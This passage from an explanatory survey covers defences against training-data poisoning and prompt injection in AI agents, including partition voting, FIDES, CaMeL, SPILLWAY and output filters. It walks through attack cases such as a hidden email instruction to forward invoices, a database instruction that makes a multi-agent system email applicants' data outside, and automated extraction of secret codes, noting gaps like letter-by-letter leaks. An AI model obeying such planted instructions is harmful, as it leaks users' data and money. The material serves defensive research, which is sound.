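Goldwasser and colleagues use the same principle for models that predict a number, when the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. The developer picks two other inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, runs the model on both, and extends the line through their answers to estimate the answer for the suspicious input. The developer repeats this with other pairs and takes the median estimate. Each input in a pair, considered separately, is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed range, so it will rarely fall where the attacker has corrupted the model. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it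 runs the model only on inputs close to the suspicious one, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

This method works whatever the attacker did to the model, as long as the model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, which the developer can check with a small sample. It can take far fewer resources than training a new model. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 input variables, the basic guarantee of an answer within 1 unit holds only if the model is within 1/2,000 of a unit on most ordinary inputs.

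Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for some yes-or-no questions, including those that a shallow decision tree can answer. They all require the true answers to be close to a known kind of simple function, and the inputs to follow a known distribution. Nobody has such a description of which photographs show cats, or of how an agent should respond to an email, so these methods cannot yet clean image classifiers or language models.

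## What has to stand beside sanitisation?

Some hostile items will get past the filter, but a developer can still limit the harm they do. With training data, the developer can restrict who contributes or limit how much one bad example can influence the model. With an agent, the developer can restrict what it is able to do after it has read a hostile email. All of these measures have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy or tasks that the system can no longer complete.

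### Recording where training data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who could have changed it. If a dataset is a list of links to photographs, its publisher can guard against later changes to the photographs with a signed snapshot. For each file, the publisher computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. A developer who later downloads the photographs recomputes the hashes and discards any file that doesn't match.

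Discarding files whose hashes have changed also removes good files. If a website compresses its photographs to save space, for example, all their hashes change. The dataset's publisher could distribute the files themselves, but that takes a lot of storage and may need the owners' permission.

A signature shows only that a file is the same as when the publisher took the snapshot. If an attacker planted a comment on a web page before then, the poisoned page gets a valid signature too. The developer also has to limit who can contribute, or how much. If each account can supply at most five documents, an attacker who needs 250 has to control 50 accounts. Accepting text only from known organisations would be stricter, but it would exclude the patients' forum along with the attacker.

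Records also help after an attack. A developer who traces one poisoned example to a contributor can remove everything else from that contributor and retrain, although retraining a large model is expensive.

### Outvoting the poison

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit what poison can do once it is in the training set. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a number from the content of each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
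2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the most common answer.

Suppose there are 11 models, and 8 classify an email as legitimate while 3 classify it as spam. A poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Each changed vote takes one from "legitimate" and adds one to "spam", which cuts the lead by two. Two poisoned examples could reduce the result to 6 votes against 5, and a third could reverse it. In general, the answer stays the same as long as the number of examples that the attacker adds or deletes is no more than

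(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, it gets one extra vote in this formula. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because the edited version may belong in a different part.

Each example's assignment has to depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to the models in rotation, inserting one at the start would shift all the others and could change every model.

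The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, so it covers poison that no filter could distinguish from honest data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poison.

The drawback is that each model trains on very little data. The last column of the table shows how many examples an attacker can add or delete before the vote is no longer guaranteed to be correct on half of the test images.

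| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

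The ordinary networks that Xu and colleagues used to test feature squeezing were 99.4% accurate on handwritten digits and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. Compared with these, voting seems to lower accuracy by about 4 to 6 points on the digits and at least 25 on CIFAR-10, though the comparison is rough because the voting systems used different network designs. In return, the CIFAR-10 developer can tolerate nine changes among 50,000 images, or 0.018%.

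The method does much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version scored 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. A developer could use it if they have good provenance records for the images but buy labels from strangers.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example to train several models. Further gains may be limited, though. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

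Voting would be very hard to apply to language-model pre-training. The winner's lead can't exceed the number of models, so tolerating 250 poisoned documents requires at least 500 models, each trained on about a 500th of the text. The developer would also need a way to take a vote on written answers, which rarely match word for word.

### Labels that follow the data

For agents, the equivalent is to let hostile text reach a model but prevent it from causing a harmful action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called FIDES that does this with labels. One label records whether data is trusted, and another records who may read it. If Maria asks her agent to summarise the furniture supplier's email, FIDES works as follows:

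1. The email tool returns the message and labels its text as untrusted. Maria's request is trusted.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted text under a name, such as "email 1", and gives only the name to the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions.
3. The planner asks a second, quarantined model to summarise "email 1". The quarantined model reads the text, including the hidden instruction to forward invoices, but it has no tools.
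4. FIDES labels the summary as untrusted too, because anything made from untrusted data is untrusted. Similarly, only people who may read all the sources may read a text made from them.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary program code compares the labels with a policy. For example, the policy may allow a payment only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the email says. The planner can then send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email requests a meeting. The attacker can influence a yes or no answer but can't fit an instruction into it. The planner can also read the whole email, but all its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the policy blocks most of the important actions.

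Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and one of the benchmark's standard attacks. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with the policy checks off, and never with them on. (AgentDojo recorded three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and found no real violation.) The researchers had labelled as untrusted exactly those fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, so the result shows that the rules work when the labels are right. A real developer would have to choose the labels without knowing where an attack will appear.

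The checks prevented a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks these by design because it can't distinguish a file that Maria wants the agent to obey from one that an attacker has changed. Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes with the stored names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

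Hiding text also leaves the planner with less information. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o was given the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. It flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. This happened to be the right outcome, but a legitimate large payment could also have triggered the change.

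Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads bug reports from the public. A hostile report contains instructions to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent may open the file, but its contents are private, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. In this release, a tool without labels counts as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label the email tool would get no protection from hostile emails, and no warning.

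### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a quarantined model, but its planner has to write the whole plan in advance. The planner receives only Maria's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarise it and shows Maria the result. An interpreter then runs the program. The hidden instruction can make the summary wrong, but it can't add a step that forwards invoices.

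*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter protects data by attaching tags, called capabilities, to every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the values and their tags to a policy, which allows or denies the call. For example, a policy can stop the program from emailing private data to somebody who isn't authorised to read it.

The program can include alternatives, such as notifying Maria only if the email mentions a deadline, but the planner has to write them without seeing the email. If Maria asks the agent to deal with everything in the email, the planner can't write the program, because the steps depend on what the supplier wants. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main difference from FIDES, where the planner can choose to read the email but loses some of its powers if it does.

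One recent comparison makes CaMeL look expensive. On a set of newly generated attacks, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports these results:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.5% | not given |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of only 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. But the attacks were fixed, and PromptArmor did badly against the adaptive attacker in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests. Rewording an attack shouldn't help against CaMeL in the same way, because its planner never reads the attack.

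CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of a company's job applicants. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

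Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data to the next agent separately, so that its planner reads only the instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. Separating the two reduced utility somewhat, though less with stronger models.

### Counting approvals as well as finished tasks

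Kolluri and colleagues, who built on FIDES, accept that such defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they think the usual comparison is unfair because many real agents ask a person before doing anything important, while in benchmarks the undefended agent acts without asking. A system with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks the policy. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced approvals by up to 1.5 times without reducing task completion.

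Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It can also ask a person to approve a piece of data instead of each action. Suppose Maria receives an email listing ten jobs for the agent. If the agent reads the email without asking her about it, she has to approve all ten actions, but if she declares the email trustworthy, the agent can do all ten after that one approval. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

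These figures don't measure one risk of approving data, because Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed that the person would say yes. If the email contains a hidden instruction, one careless approval would make that instruction trusted too.

### Checking where an action goes

*SPILLWAY* combines a sanitiser with a check on where each message or payment is going, and doesn't need a quarantined model or a plan written in advance. It relies on tools returning some data in separate fields. The supplier's address appears in the email's sender field, but the outside address in the hidden instruction appears only in the body.

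Before the agent sends anything, fixed rules check the recipient. They allow a recipient that Maria named, or one that a tool returned in a field meant for addresses or accounts, unless it also appears in the free text. This blocks the attack, but it also blocks some legitimate requests, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. A language model therefore reviews the refusals and can reverse some of them.

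The sanitiser also uses fixed rules to remove forged turns, text that tells the agent what to do, and claims that a supplier's bank account has changed. SPILLWAY keeps a copy of the removed text, and the reviewing model is not allowed to approve any recipient that appears in it.

The developers tested the parts separately on AgentDojo, using the small model Qwen3-8B and the benchmark's standard attack:

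- The recipient check alone stopped every attempt to send something to the attacker.
- Adding the sanitiser raised the share of tasks completed under attack by about 10 points in both messaging and travel, to 29% and 34%. An agent that hasn't read the attack doesn't waste its effort on actions that the check will refuse.
- Adding the reviewing model without the sanitiser raised completion of banking tasks by 4 points, but the model also approved a payment to the attacker's account. With the sanitiser, that account was in the removed text, so the model never got to consider it.

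The sanitiser may help less outside this benchmark, because its rules include the markers that the standard attack puts around its instructions. The developers replayed attacks written for other systems, and at most 1.4% of any one set succeeded, but nobody adapted an attack to SPILLWAY itself. SPILLWAY also lowered the share of messaging tasks that Qwen3-8B completed under attack, from 42% with no defence to 29%.

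A check on recipients also doesn't cover what the agent sends. Maria's attacker controls the supplier's real email account. If an email from that account contained an instruction to reply with her recent invoices, the reply would go to an address in the sender field, so the check should allow it. The sanitiser would then have to detect the instruction, and it might miss a reworded one.

### Checking what comes out

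A developer can also check the model's answer before anyone receives it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secret codes in the instructions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared nine configurations, including one with no defence. An automated attacker tried to extract the codes, sending ten messages per round and revising them after each round. The table shows when each single defence first failed badly, which in practice meant that the chatbot revealed all or nearly all of the codes.

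| Defence | Round of serious failure |
| --- | --- |
| Input sanitisation (patterns and a classifier) | 39 |
| Orders never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Tags around the user's message | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules at the end | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing text from the instructions. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with the other defences.

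The task was unusually easy to check because the developer knew the three secrets in advance and no legitimate answer had to include them. An input filter has to recognise every possible way of asking for a secret, while the output filter only has to search for a few known strings. By contrast, a filter on Maria's outgoing email can't simply block invoice numbers, because she sometimes needs to send an invoice.

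The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if the answer contained the exact text, which is much the same test the filter applies. If the model had spelled out a code letter by letter or written it in another alphabet, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. They acknowledge this weakness. They also work for a company that sells tests of this kind.

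Deep and colleagues' last experiment is more favourable to the other defences than their conclusion suggests. They combined every defence except the output filter and ran 5,000 attacks. Only 23 leaked anything, and the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where revealing a single secret scores 0.30. So no secret leaked word for word, although each of those defences had failed on its own. They still recommend keeping secrets out of prompts, which is safest because a model can't reveal a secret it was never given.

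### What Microsoft and the UK's cyber agency advise

Microsoft and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both want limits that don't depend on the model recognising an attack. David C's advice for the centre was to withhold powerful tools from a model that reads strangers' emails. Microsoft lets the agent keep those tools but blocks them when untrusted text could influence their use. The first approach is simpler and can't fail because of a missing label, but it restricts the agent even when all its data is trustworthy.

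Microsoft recommends FIDES for agents that read outside content and can send messages, spend money or change important systems. It considers ordinary tool use acceptable where "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That standard may be too relaxed for a tool that assesses job applicants, where a wrong answer can deny someone an interview.

Microsoft, which is promoting its own alternative, also describes sanitisation as "lossy" and in need of constant adjustment as attackers adapt. The evidence supports both criticisms, but they are reasons not to rely on sanitisation alone.

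### Where sanitisation still helps

Controls on actions leave a gap that sanitisation can partly fill. In FIDES and CaMeL, the quarantined model still reads the hostile email, so an attacker can make it write an empty or false summary. No tool call breaks the policy, but Maria still gets wrong information. Removing the hostile sentence first would prevent this.

Paraphrasing, a form of sanitisation, can stop some injection attacks but not all. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested attacks written to resemble the professional documents around them. Paraphrasing each document before the agent read it consistently stopped more attacks than Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. But 3–13% of attacks on financial tasks still succeeded.

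For an agent that can make payments, that rate is far too high without a separate limit on where the money can go. With such a limit, a sanitiser that removes most attacks leads to fewer blocked actions and approval requests. A person who rarely gets these requests may also read each one more carefully.
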